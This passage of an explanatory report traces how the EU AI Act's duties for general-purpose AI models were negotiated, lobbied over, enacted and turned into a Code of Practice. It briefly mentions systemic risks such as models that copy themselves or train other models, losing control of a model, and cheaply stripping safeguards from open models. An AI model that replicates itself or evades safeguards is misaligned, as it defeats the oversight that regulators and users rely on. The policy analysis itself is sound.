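Parliament's negotiators had expected a proposal like this and disliked it. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, said on 14 November that the Council seemed to want "basically nothing for the smaller models" and perhaps transparency for the bigger ones, which she called "an absolute no go". Even Voss, who was not keen on heavy rules, said that Parliament could not accept the three governments' proposal, according to TIME's *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*. In March he had attacked a plan to treat systems like ChatGPT as high-risk, saying it would catch many activities "that are not risky at all". The co-rapporteur Brando Benifei was more flexible, suggesting on 15 November that legislators might break the deadlock by leaving foundation models to later implementing acts, though he did not want that outcome.

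Researchers, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the AI critic Gary Marcus, also voiced concern about weakening the rules. On 28 November a group of AI experts wrote to the German government that if the Act dropped foundation models, people would regard it as "a historic failure". The creative industries also wanted binding rules, mainly to make developers reveal where their training data came from (Fortune, 2023).

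The Commission tried to keep the tiers in a proposal on 19 November, the day after the non-paper. Its text replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and adopted the idea of model cards. It kept an upper tier for models with systemic risk, which regulators would at first identify by training compute. Wang gives the threshold as 10^26 operations, ten times the figure in the final Act. Accounts differ on the duties in that tier. Kohn and van Neerven mention additional monitoring obligations, while TIME, which had seen the proposal, described only an extra, non-binding code of conduct.

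Negotiators discussed the Commission's text on 21 November and expected to build on it, but did not reach an agreement. Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported that another technical meeting on 27 November ended without progress on foundation models. The last planned trilogue was on 6 December, and the European Parliament elections in June 2024 made February the practical deadline for a deal. France, Germany and Italy needed only one more government to block the law, so the other governments could not safely ignore them.

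### Do the risks lie in applications?

There is a serious case that models carry no risks of their own, and if so, duties on their developers would add expense without reducing risk. A model does nothing until somebody uses it, and the same model can suggest recipes or rank job applicants. The Act already covered systems that rank job applicants. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told TIME that rules for applications were the only enforceable kind and, in Europe, "the only way to prevent US regulatory capture", meaning that the large American developers would end up shaping any rules for models to suit themselves. Mistral had about twenty employees at the time, and much of the work of compliance costs the same regardless of a company's size.

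Measuring a model's risk was also a problem. In October, Google asked negotiators to reject the top tier, comparing it to inspecting the details of how a car is made instead of running crash tests. The German AI Association (2023), which represents more than 400 AI companies, argued that training compute was an impractical and inflexible way to sort models, and that nobody had sufficiently clear and lasting criteria for "systemic risk". Percy Liang had said something similar in 2021, and two years later the science of testing models was still immature.

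But some harms happen before any application exists. A developer that collects personal data or copyrighted books to train a model may already have wronged somebody, whatever its customers do with the model. The AI Now Institute had made this argument about privacy in April. Bareis also argued that the non-paper would shift costs from a few developers to thousands of small companies and public agencies.

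Misuse is even harder to reconcile with the governments' position. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for help breaking into a hospital's computers. They are not selling a high-risk system, and a regulator may find no company between the developer and the user. Only the developer can make the model refuse, or test beforehand whether it does. The governments seem to have accepted this, since they wanted their code to ensure "the security of the foundation models against abuse". They also wanted model cards to include red-teaming results, which would be of little use if the models had no risks of their own.

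Google's comparison with cars has the same weakness. Cars are crash-tested before sale, regardless of where their owners will drive them. The closest equivalent for AI is a safety test of the model, which is roughly what the top tier would have required.

So the premise, as the governments stated it, was wrong. They could more reasonably argue that the EU should not write detailed, binding tests into law before anyone knew how to run them. That argument supports flexible or delayed duties for the most capable models, but it is a weak reason to exempt every developer from a binding duty to tell its customers what they need to know.

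In a statement published on 30 November, the German AI Association agreed with the three governments that the law should focus on applications, and it opposed the tiers. But it also wanted a clearly defined list of minimum duties for model developers. Its members included many small companies that built on other people's models, and it warned that without proper documentation these companies faced a liability risk they could not manage. They might then stop using AI, or turn to developers rich enough to promise to cover their customers' legal costs. Those developers were mostly American, so Mistral and Aleph Alpha could have lost customers if models were left unregulated.

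### What the two companies did

The public campaign began in late June 2023, about two weeks after Parliament adopted its position. Executives of more than 150 European companies signed an open letter to the EU institutions. They warned that developers and users of foundation models would face "disproportionate compliance costs and disproportionate liability risks", and that Europe would fall behind the United States in productivity. The letter's organisers were René Obermann, who chaired the board of Airbus; Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, whose venture fund had invested in Mistral; and Cédric O, an adviser to Mistral and one of its owners.

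The letter's complaint had some basis. A Stanford study that Corporate Europe Observatory cites found that the leading developers mostly fell short of the duties in Parliament's text, especially on disclosing copyrighted data and energy use. But the companies had chosen not to publish that information, so the study is better evidence that they disliked the duties than that they couldn't meet them.

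O was France's secretary of state for digital affairs until 2022. That year he told a technology conference in New York, "As far as I'm concerned, we need more regulation", even if that meant different rules in Europe and America. The quotation comes from a report by Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which drew on research by its partners LobbyControl in Germany and the Observatoire des Multinationales in France. By October 2023 O was warning that the AI Act could "kill" Mistral. He wrote that the provisions on foundation models were "counterproductive" and in effect banned European large language models. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, argued with him on X and objected to former officeholders engaging in politics related to their old portfolios.

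Corporate Europe Observatory makes a more serious allegation, that O had a conflict of interest. It says France's transparency authority had barred him from lobbying his former government colleagues and from owning shares in technology companies. The report cites no finding that he broke either condition and includes no reply from him. O publicly defended his change of view at the time by arguing that these particular rules would stop European companies from developing. He could have wanted more regulation in general and still opposed a specific article that Parliament wrote a year later. But his financial interests had also changed, and his public statements alone cannot settle whether those interests or his objections to the rules mattered more.

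Mistral gained access to senior officials quickly. Little more than two months after its founding, its representatives met Roberto Viola, who headed the Commission department responsible for the Act. O and Mensch both sat on a committee that advised the French government on generative AI, alongside people from Google and Meta. President Macron invited Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, to dinner at the Élysée Palace. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, later wrote on Twitter that he had said something one week and seen the state announce a policy based on it the next.

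Polu's remark may well have been about money, though the watchdog treats it as evidence that the dinner influenced France's position on the AI Act. Wang dates the post to 15 June 2023, five months before the non-paper and in the same month that Macron announced €500 million for AI "champions".

The evidence on Aleph Alpha is stronger. Between June and November 2023 the company had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, the economy minister Robert Habeck and the digital minister Volker Wissing. In August its founder, Jonas Andrulis, attended a cabinet retreat and met the whole government. LobbyControl obtained papers in which the company argued that the law should regulate applications, not models. Andrulis said the same in public in October, on a panel with Habeck: "Use cases yes, but foundational technology not at all." Habeck warned there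 that very large companies could cope with rules that smaller ones like Aleph Alpha might not survive.

Aleph Alpha described its role differently. A spokesperson told TIME that in public hearings the company had advised officials on how large language models work, and had recommended which capabilities lawmakers should consider in a "sensible and technology-based approach". That is a fair description of giving evidence to a hearing, but it does not cover the private meetings or the argument in the company's own papers.

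### Was Mistral a front for Microsoft?

In February 2024, two months after the political agreement on the Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which would invest €15 million in the company. Mistral would train and distribute its models on Microsoft's servers. This embarrassed politicians who had defended Mistral as Europe's answer to American technology. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the companies had already been preparing the deal during the negotiations. According to Bertuzzi, many people involved in the talks had noticed the big American companies lobbying less towards the end, because Mistral was doing their "dirty work". Green MEPs asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying.

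Corporate Europe Observatory includes no response from either company to this suspicion, but Mensch had made relevant public statements before the deal. In mid-November 2023 he wrote on X that Mistral only wanted rules that gave no unfair advantage to established companies, none of which was European. He had also told the *Financial Times* that "we compete with everybody".

The evidence that Mistral was a front for Microsoft is weak. Microsoft's €15 million investment was small beside the €105 million that Mistral had raised within weeks of its founding. A front would also presumably have asked for what Microsoft wanted, and Mistral did not. In a paper of 13 October, Microsoft asked negotiators to regulate only "the most capable category of models", which would have included those of OpenAI, in which Microsoft had a large stake. Mistral's official position was that regulating models made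 no sense at all, and the governments ruled out a special tier for the most capable ones. Microsoft would still have gained from the non-paper, but that does not show that Microsoft was behind it.

### Lobbying and the other explanations

Wang asks why two small companies succeeded where Google and Microsoft had failed. Heavy lobbying had not stopped Parliament from toughening its text in the spring. MEPs registered 67 meetings on AI in March 2023, the busiest month, and still added duties for foundation models. Wang tests three possible explanations: that the European companies had better access to their own governments, that they made different arguments, or that politicians found them more believable. The arguments were much the same, since both groups talked about European competitiveness. Wang concludes that the two companies benefited from privileged access and greater credibility,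 helped by values they shared with the EU, such as technological sovereignty. Wang acknowledges that the evidence on credibility is indirect.

The argument about access relies on there being few records of American companies lobbying national governments. But Corporate Europe Observatory obtained papers from the Swedish government showing that Google and Microsoft had sent several position papers to member states during the trilogues. Meta sent them a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of provisions. The chief executives of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft also toured Europe and met heads of state. The American companies had access, although it may have been less close, but they could not offer Macron or Scholz a French or German competitor to OpenAI.

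This suggests that industrial policy mattered at least as much as lobbying. In April 2023, before Aleph Alpha's series of meetings, an internal memo at the German economy ministry recommended making the ministry more visible in AI because the subject was getting so much press. In August the German government announced that it would almost double public funding for AI research, to nearly €1 billion. SAP and Bosch had invested in Aleph Alpha, and the state of Baden-Württemberg was using its technology. Habeck said that Europe would not have "won much" if it had the best regulation but no companies of its own.

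Digital sovereignty, the wish not to depend on foreign technology, was another reason to oppose the rules. A Commission briefing for a 2023 meeting with Mistral noted that 73 per cent of foundation models came from the United States and 15 per cent from China. *Negotiating the EU AI Act* (Haziyev, 2025), a Vienna master's thesis comparing France and Germany, attributes the French position to a centralised state and a long-standing desire for strategic autonomy. It finds Germany more cautious and more concerned with legal clarity and accountability. That contrast may be right for the negotiation as a whole, but it makes November harder to explain, because Germany signed the same paper as France.

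Pressure from the business-friendly Free Democrats on their coalition partners does not explain Germany's position well either, because leading ministers from all three governing parties publicly expressed similar views. Scholz, a Social Democrat, and Habeck, a Green, had both argued in October against holding back AI development in Europe. Wissing, a Free Democrat, told Reuters that Germany needed to regulate applications and not the technology to play in the "top AI league", according to ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*.

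The national champions explanation fits Italy poorly, since neither company was Italian. Italy hosted the late October meeting in Rome where the three countries' economy ministers promised to reduce "unnecessary administrative burdens" on companies. Its representation in Brussels did not answer TIME's questions about the non-paper. The Italian government may have wanted a share in Franco-German industrial cooperation, but there is little evidence for any Italian motive.

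The non-paper was a smaller change of position than commentators suggested when they called it a U-turn. The three governments had accepted duties for general-purpose AI in December 2022, but that text postponed them pending an impact assessment and included an escape clause. Parliament's version of June 2023 had neither the delay nor the clause. When the governments asked for an observation period and an impact assessment in November, they were partly returning to their 2022 position. They went further than that by opposing any binding duties on models beyond the model card.

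Sabbaghian and Singh (2025), in *Strategic Governance and Soft Power*, argue against assuming that the companies captured the process. They treat the two start-ups as participants in a system that invites companies to help write rules, but warn that access to it is unequal. The warning deserves more weight than the general point, because anyone can answer a public consultation but very few people get to meet the whole German cabinet. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 recorded meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials in the period it covered in 2023. Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics.

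On balance, Mistral and Aleph Alpha supplied the argument and some of the urgency to governments that already wanted a European AI industry. Nothing in the record shows that France or Germany would have agreed to Spain's draft if the two companies had kept quiet. But without them, the phrase about applications and technology probably would not have appeared in quite that form.

The episode fits poorly with the charge that safety advocates provoked the governments by asking for too much. The governments did reject the top tier, the part of the draft closest to what safety advocates wanted. But they also rejected binding duties for ordinary models, which copyright holders, digital-rights groups and many downstream companies had demanded for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. The non-paper does not mention catastrophic risk. Critics of the safety advocates can fairly point to its complaint about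 "un-tested norms", which applied most strongly to audits for systemic risk. But according to Wang, Mensch said in a podcast that November that regulators should concentrate on the most powerful models, while opposing a duty to disclose training data. At least on that occasion, he found the safety tier easier to accept than the transparency rules.

### What became of the champions

Both companies accepted the Act after negotiators weakened it. Mensch told *Le Monde* that the final version was "perfectly manageable for us", and Andrulis called it "fine". Both later signed the Code of Practice.

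They were less successful as national champions. By January 2025, according to a Bloomberg report in Fortune, well-funded AI start-ups in Germany and Britain had "sputtered or stopped making major models", and Mistral was the only European company left with a plausible claim to compete with OpenAI and Google. Investors had valued Mistral at €5.8 billion the year before, while OpenAI's reported valuation was $157 billion. Mensch denied that Mistral was for sale.

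## What was agreed in December 2023, and what must model developers do?

Negotiators broke the deadlock by keeping binding rules for models but making them light for most developers. Under the final Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also test and secure them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. France, Germany and Italy had wanted a code instead of binding duties, but the code became a way for providers to show that they comply with those duties.

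### What each side gave up

The final trilogue opened at 3 p.m. on Wednesday 6 December 2023. Negotiators settled the rules for general-purpose models in the first session, which lasted 22 hours, Agence Europe reported. They returned on Friday morning to argue about banned practices and policing, and finished shortly before midnight.

The rules for models had changed considerably in the preceding week. On 28 November the Spanish presidency sent ambassadors a Council of the EU note with a draft that would have required every provider to evaluate its model with standardised tests. A model would have entered the upper tier if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. A leaked draft of 6 December, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), required evaluation only in the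 upper tier and no longer put models there automatically for having many business users. But it lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 operations.

Without that tenfold cut, the upper tier would probably have had no models in it. Outside estimates suggest that GPT-4, the most capable model then on sale, was trained with about 2 × 10^25 operations, well below a 10^26 threshold. The Council presidency may have copied the 10^26 figure from President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October, which used it for a reporting duty.

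Parliament gave up more on ordinary models. Its June text would have required every developer of a foundation model to assess risks with independent experts. Under the Act, only upper-tier providers must assess and reduce risks, and its articles do not require even them to involve outsiders. The top-tier rules discussed in October had included independent audits, so safety advocates lost something too. The three governments dropped their opposition to binding duties and to two tiers.

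Luca Bertuzzi, who covered the talks for Euractiv, described a wider trade in *Landmark AI Deal*, an article for the think tank CEPA. In his account, Parliament accepted an exemption for military AI and let the police use facial recognition in some cases, in return for the model rules and several bans. The timetable fits this only loosely, because Parliament had its model rules by Thursday lunchtime and gave way on policing on Friday. But a trilogue deal is agreed as a package, so holding out on Friday would have put the model rules at risk. If there was a trade, digital-rights groups lost by it, since police facial recognition was one of their main concerns.

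Parliament got binding rules for models, and Agence Europe judged that its approach "seems to have prevailed". But the governments did better on the content of the rules than that suggests, because the duties on ordinary models are fairly close to a compulsory model card with copyright rules attached. Thierry Breton, the Commissioner responsible, said negotiators had calibrated the approach "in order to avoid excessive burden" (Breton (2023), in *Statement by Commissioner Breton*).

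| | Parliament, June 2023 | Non-paper, November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | Code of conduct; only the model card is mandatory | Binding; a code of practice is one way to show compliance |
| Tiers | One set of duties, with extras for generative models | One set for all | Two tiers, with the upper one presumed above 10^25 FLOP |
| Assessing and reducing risks | Every provider, with independent experts | No set duty; the card reports bias studies and red-teaming | Upper tier only |
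| Information for downstream firms | Documentation and instructions | The published card | Documentation, including the origin of training data |
| Training data and copyright | Generative models: summary of copyrighted material | Not among the card's suggested contents | Copyright policy and public summary of all training content |
| Telling the authorities | Registration in an EU database | A new body may check the cards | Notification to the Commission, upper tier only |
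| Sanctions | Fines | None at first | Fines, from August 2026 |

### Duties for every provider

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model applies however the provider sells it, but leaves out models that a company uses only for research or prototyping before release. The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as it stood in July 2026, gives the provider of any such model four duties:

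- write technical documentation covering how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and hand this to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

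A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

The copyright duty relies on a 2019 directive that lets companies copy works for text and data mining unless the rights holder has opted out. Providers must find and respect those opt-outs. According to the Act's recitals, this applies wherever the training took place, so that no provider gains an advantage by training under laxer law. But recitals explain a law without creating duties, and copyright law normally applies only within the territory that enacted it, so a court may have to decide how far the duty extends outside the EU. The Act also does not say whether developers owe rights holders any money.

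The December draft described the training summary as "comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", with a list of the main datasets and a narrative account of the rest. A novelist might learn from it that a developer used a large archive of books, but probably not whether the archive included hers.

For the twelve-person firm with the hiring tool, the developer's duty to give it information matters most. The developer must tell the firm the type and origin of the training data and how it was curated, and keep this information up to date. The Slovenian text and the non-paper would have given the firm no right to it, and the French draft of 2022 would have let the developer avoid the duty by forbidding recruitment in its terms of use. But the account of how the developer looked for bias goes in the technical documentation, which only authorities can request. The developer may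 also protect its trade secrets, and Article 53 drops the requirement in Parliament's April 2023 draft that it keep answering the firm's questions.

The technical documentation must also cover energy use. In December the European Parliament's press release on the deal, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, listed reports on energy efficiency among the stricter duties Parliament had won for the most powerful models. The published law applies the energy requirement to ordinary models too, but the public does not see the information.

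### The open-source exemption

On the second day of the trilogue, Reuters' *EU's AI Act could exclude open-source models from regulation* (2023) reported on the leaked draft. The exemption that became law is narrower than that headline suggests. It frees a provider from the two documentation duties if the licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model and the provider publishes the weights (the trained numbers), the architecture and information on how to use the model. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a training summary, and the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

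This makes some sense for the hiring firm, which can test an open model as much as it likes and even retrain it. But the firm cannot tell from the weights where the training data came from, and in that respect an open model may leave it worse off than a closed one.

The European Commission defined "open source" strictly in its 2025 guidelines. A licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires companies with very many users to get separate permission. This appears to exclude Meta's licence for its Llama models. A provider also loses the exemption if it charges for the model, for instance by giving access only to users who buy support.

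### The upper tier

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model enters the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10^25 operations, or if the Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. The European Union's *Annex XIII* (2024) lists what the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, test results and the model's reach. The annex retains the figure of 10,000 business users as a reason to presume that a model has a high impact on the market.

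The legal definitions give little help in borderline cases. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and systemic risk is risk specific to high-impact capabilities. In *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* (2024), the lawyer Innocenzo Genna calls this tautological and argues that the Commission could conduct "a real industrial policy" by choosing which models to designate. The Commission does have discretion, but a provider can challenge a designation in court, and the compute presumption applies equally to French and American models.

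One word in the definition of systemic risk changed after the political deal. The December draft, and the version Genna analysed the following April, covered risks that had a significant market impact because of the model's reach *and* had foreseeable harmful effects. The published definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, has "or" instead of "and". Read literally, it requires only one of the two, a much wider test than the one the politicians had in front of them.

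Under *Article 52*, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the capability test, or of learning that its model will meet it. Developers reserve computing power well in advance, so they usually know before training ends. A provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it, but it must prove this, and the Commission decides. If the Commission has designated a model on its own initiative, the provider can ask it to reconsider after six months, with new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the systemic-risk tier.

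Article 55 then adds four duties. The provider must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, or red-teaming;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale or use;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

The word "development" matters in the second duty because a company can lose control of a model, or have it stolen, before it sells anything. The November draft had covered only risks from putting a model on the market and using it.

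The recitals name the risks that legislators had in mind, and the long list reflects the coalition behind the rules. The risks include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes and the spread of discriminatory content (European Union, 2024). They also include help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Those last items came from safety research and were already in the draft of 6 December.

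Article 56 leaves it to codes of practice to settle which tests a developer should run and how much remaining risk is acceptable, since Article 55 specifies neither. The AI Office helps industry and others write these codes. The Code was due by 2 May 2025 but was ten weeks late. If no adequate code had been ready when the duties began to apply that August, the Commission could have written common rules itself. Providers outside the upper tier can sign up to only the parts that concern them.

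A provider that does not sign the Code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. A provider that departs from the Code could still try to prove that it had met the underlying duty. Genna treats a breach of a code as equivalent to a breach of the Act, but the Act's articles contain no such rule.

### The arithmetic of 10^25

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in training, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations while the computer works out how to correct it. That gives a simple approximation:

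training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes roughly 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations, which is below the Act's threshold of 10^25.

| Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Approximate compute | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Below |
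| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above |
| 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | Below |

The first two rows match Llama models that Meta released in 2024. The third is DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, so counting all of them would make the estimate of training compute about eighteen times too high.

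The approximation covers only the main training run. The legal count is cumulative and includes other work that improves the model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. A developer just under the threshold by the approximation may therefore be over it by the legal count.

Legislators set the compute threshold to cover little more than the best models of the day. The Commission thought at the time that GPT-4, and probably Google's Gemini, exceeded it. By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, had counted more than 30 models above the threshold, and the total can only have risen since.

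Compute is quite a good way to identify which companies to regulate. Developers can calculate it before training a model, but nobody can test the model's abilities until afterwards. Compute is also expensive, so the rule doesn't affect universities or most small companies.

Training compute is a poor measure of danger. DeepSeek-V3 beat the original GPT-4 on most standard tests with perhaps a sixth of the compute, because developers had learned to train more efficiently. If GPT-4's abilities justified extra duties in 2023, the same duties should apply to a model with the same abilities, even if it took less compute to train. The measure also leaves out the computation a model uses when it answers, and newer models often do better on hard problems by working on them for longer. A small model that specialises in biology might be more useful for making a pathogen than a large chatbot, yet be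 too narrow to count as general-purpose.

The compute threshold also covers models that are no longer unusually capable. The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, which are now far ahead of GPT-4, but the threshold has not changed. The provider of an unremarkable model above the threshold can try to rebut the presumption that it has such capabilities. It must still notify the Commission and make its case, which the Commission may reject.

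The drafters knew that compute is an imperfect measure of capability. In the recitals, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they describe it as only one of the relevant approximations and say that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and risk. The power to designate models below the threshold exists for cases that compute misses.

The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Under Article 51, it must adopt a delegated act when the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art, and it can also add benchmarks. Parliament or the Council can veto a delegated act. The Spanish presidency had wanted implementing acts, which would have let national officials vote on the Commission's draft. In November it told governments that it might have to accept delegated acts in some places, and it did so for the threshold.

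### Who counts as a provider, and what it costs

A company that releases a model under its own name can be its provider even if the model is free or someone else developed it for the company. The Commission's guidelines of 18 July 2025 cover harder cases. They are not binding, since only the courts can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they set out how the AI Office will read it. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes them as part of a package accompanying the start of the duties that August.

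The guidelines also replaced an earlier rule of thumb for which models count as general-purpose. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) had cited a recital saying that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count. By the formula above, a model of that size would need nearly 17 trillion training tokens to reach the guidelines' threshold of 10^23 operations, so the change took many small models out of the rules.

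Many companies adapt models trained by others, and they feared that doing so would make them providers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that this happens only in exceptional cases. As a guide, the modification must use more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the hiring firm trained the 70-billion-parameter model further on 100 million tokens of CVs and job advertisements, it would use about 4.2 × 10^19 operations. The threshold for that model is 2.1 × 10^24, about 50,000 times more. A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes, unless the result is a model with systemic risk.

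The rule protects small firms well, but compute is the wrong measure for safety. Stripping the safeguards from an open model takes very little compute, so someone who does this and publishes the result may make the model far more dangerous without becoming its provider.

The guidelines also treat the hiring firm as a model's provider if it builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU when the developer has clearly prohibited anyone from distributing or using the model there. The firm would then have to document training it had no part in, so in practice it would need to choose another supplier.

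Compliance costs are harder to estimate because the Commission's impact assessment predates the model duties. As a rough illustration, ten full-time staff at €150,000 each would cost €1.5 million a year. That is 3 per cent of a €50 million training bill, which is within the "tens of millions" the Commission gives for a model at the threshold for the heavier duties. Mistral had about twenty employees in November 2023, so hiring ten compliance staff would have increased its headcount by half. Both sides could therefore describe the burden honestly and reach opposite conclusions. But the heavier duties begin only at a level of spending that a company of twenty people cannot reach without a great deal of outside money, and a company with that much money can usually afford the staff.

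### Ratification

The morning after politicians announced the deal, Bertuzzi told Hendrix (2023), in *Europe Advances Its AI Act*, that some articles still had no agreed text and that some sources were too tired to remember details they had settled twelve hours earlier. Bertuzzi thought France and Germany were unlikely to vote the law down, but warned that political points could still change while officials worked out the technical details.

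France tried to change the agreed rules. According to Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024), President Macron's government still thought the training summary was too broad and the compute threshold too low. The second objection is easy to understand, because a European company hoping to catch up with GPT-4 would expect to cross the threshold.

Belgium, which took over the Council presidency in January 2024, presented the final text on 24 January and scheduled the ambassadors' vote for 2 February. Mangin reported in *EU Member States voice their concerns and questions before voting* that several delegations wanted clarification on open source and some wanted a smaller role for the AI Office. France and Germany reportedly also wanted to reopen the question of general-purpose systems. Belgium refused to make significant changes, leaving member states with what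 Bertuzzi (2024) called a "take-it-or-leave-it" choice. Bertuzzi also reported that France tried to delay the vote and gather enough opposition to win concessions or reject the deal.

The attempt failed when Germany dropped out. Volker Wissing, the digital minister, had become isolated within the coalition and announced on 30 January that Germany would support the text. Without Germany, France and Italy fell well short of a blocking minority. Italy held the presidency of the G7, where AI was a major topic, and wanted to avoid a public dispute. The French government was divided: the economy ministry opposed the text, the culture ministry wanted to protect rights holders, and the interior ministry was content with the exemptions for the police. All 27 ambassadors approved the Act.

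France said its support came with "strict conditions", but it gained little. It obtained a regular update of the threshold and a mention of business secrecy in a recital, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*. The European Commission's written promise was weaker than a regular update. In its *Statement of the Commission on the AI Act implementation work* (2024), it undertook to "take into account" how quickly models were improving when it updated the parameters, but gave no date or new number.

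Parliament approved the Act by a wide margin on 13 March 2024, and ministers approved it on 21 May. In a statement attached to the ministers' vote, France again asked for the classification rules to keep up with technology (Council of the EU, *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024). Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) reported in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* that in January 2025 France urged the Commission to revise the threshold before the duties began to apply that August. In the official text of July 2026, the threshold was still 10^25 floating-point operations.

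## Why was the Code of Practice contested?

The Act left the Code of Practice to settle which systemic risks the developers of the most capable models must test for, who should do the testing and how much risk may remain. Developers thought the Code's drafters were adding duties that legislators had rejected, while rights groups and authors thought the drafters were giving way to the developers. Both complaints had some basis. Between the second draft and the final text, the drafters shortened the list of compulsory risks and dropped a check on copyright, but they kept external evaluation of new models, which developers also opposed.

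### Why a code, and what signing does

Methods for testing models were still immature in 2023, and amending an EU law takes years. The EU usually deals with this through a harmonised standard, a technical document from a European standards body. A company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the law. But standards are also slow to produce, and the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) described the Code as a possible "bridge" until a standard exists. A code was also easier for France, Germany and Italy to accept because they had proposed one themselves.

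The Commission and the AI Board, where national governments sit, have confirmed that following the Code is an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance by other means. But as the law firm Mishcon de Reya noted in *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025), signing brings no presumption of conformity, so the AI Office could still find that a signatory had broken the Act.

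Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* quotes the official position that the Code creates no new obligations and extends no existing ones, which is legally correct. In practice, though, the AI Office now has one endorsed description of good compliance, and a developer that does less will have to explain why its own method is good enough. The Commission could also have formalised the Code through an implementing act. Companies therefore had good reason to fight over the Code's wording, even though it was voluntary.

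### Thirteen drafters, a thousand participants

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, none with a financial interest in the outcome, to chair four working groups. Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert led the group on transparency and copyright. Matthias Samwald led the one on risk assessment, and Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch MEP, led the one on governance. Yoshua Bengio, who had publicly supported binding rules in November 2023, led the group on technical safeguards.

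The drafters worked quickly. A public consultation closed in September 2024 with 427 submissions. The first draft followed on 14 November, the second on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Participants sent 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second, which was open for comment over Christmas, until 15 January. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs admitted that they had not had enough time to produce a more detailed proposal.

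The second draft had 21 commitments, each broken down into measures, many of which had "key performance indicators" for checking progress. The third had 18 commitments and no indicators. The number of commitments that applied only to the most capable models fell from 19 in the second draft to 16 in the third and 10 in the final text, although the drafters merged some commitments rather than dropping them.

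The Act's deadline of 2 May 2025 passed without a final version of the Code. According to a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025), the Code was supposed to clarify a law from the Commission's previous term, but the new Commission wanted to cut red tape and catch up in AI. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, had already promised in February that the Code would not create "any extra burden". The Commission published the final version on 10 July, 23 days before the duties began to apply.

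### Who got a hearing

On 30 April 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl accused the AI Office of favouring large technology companies. Their study, *Coded for Privileged Access*, drew on interviews with insiders, some anonymous, and on lobbying papers that companies had sent to governments. It found that the chairs held dedicated workshops for model developers, and that 15 of the companies on the reported invitation list, nearly half, were American. About 350 other organisations took part only in working groups and large plenary meetings, where they could submit questions in advance through an app, vote for one another's questions and react with emojis, but could not unmute themselves. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when, according to one participant, the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

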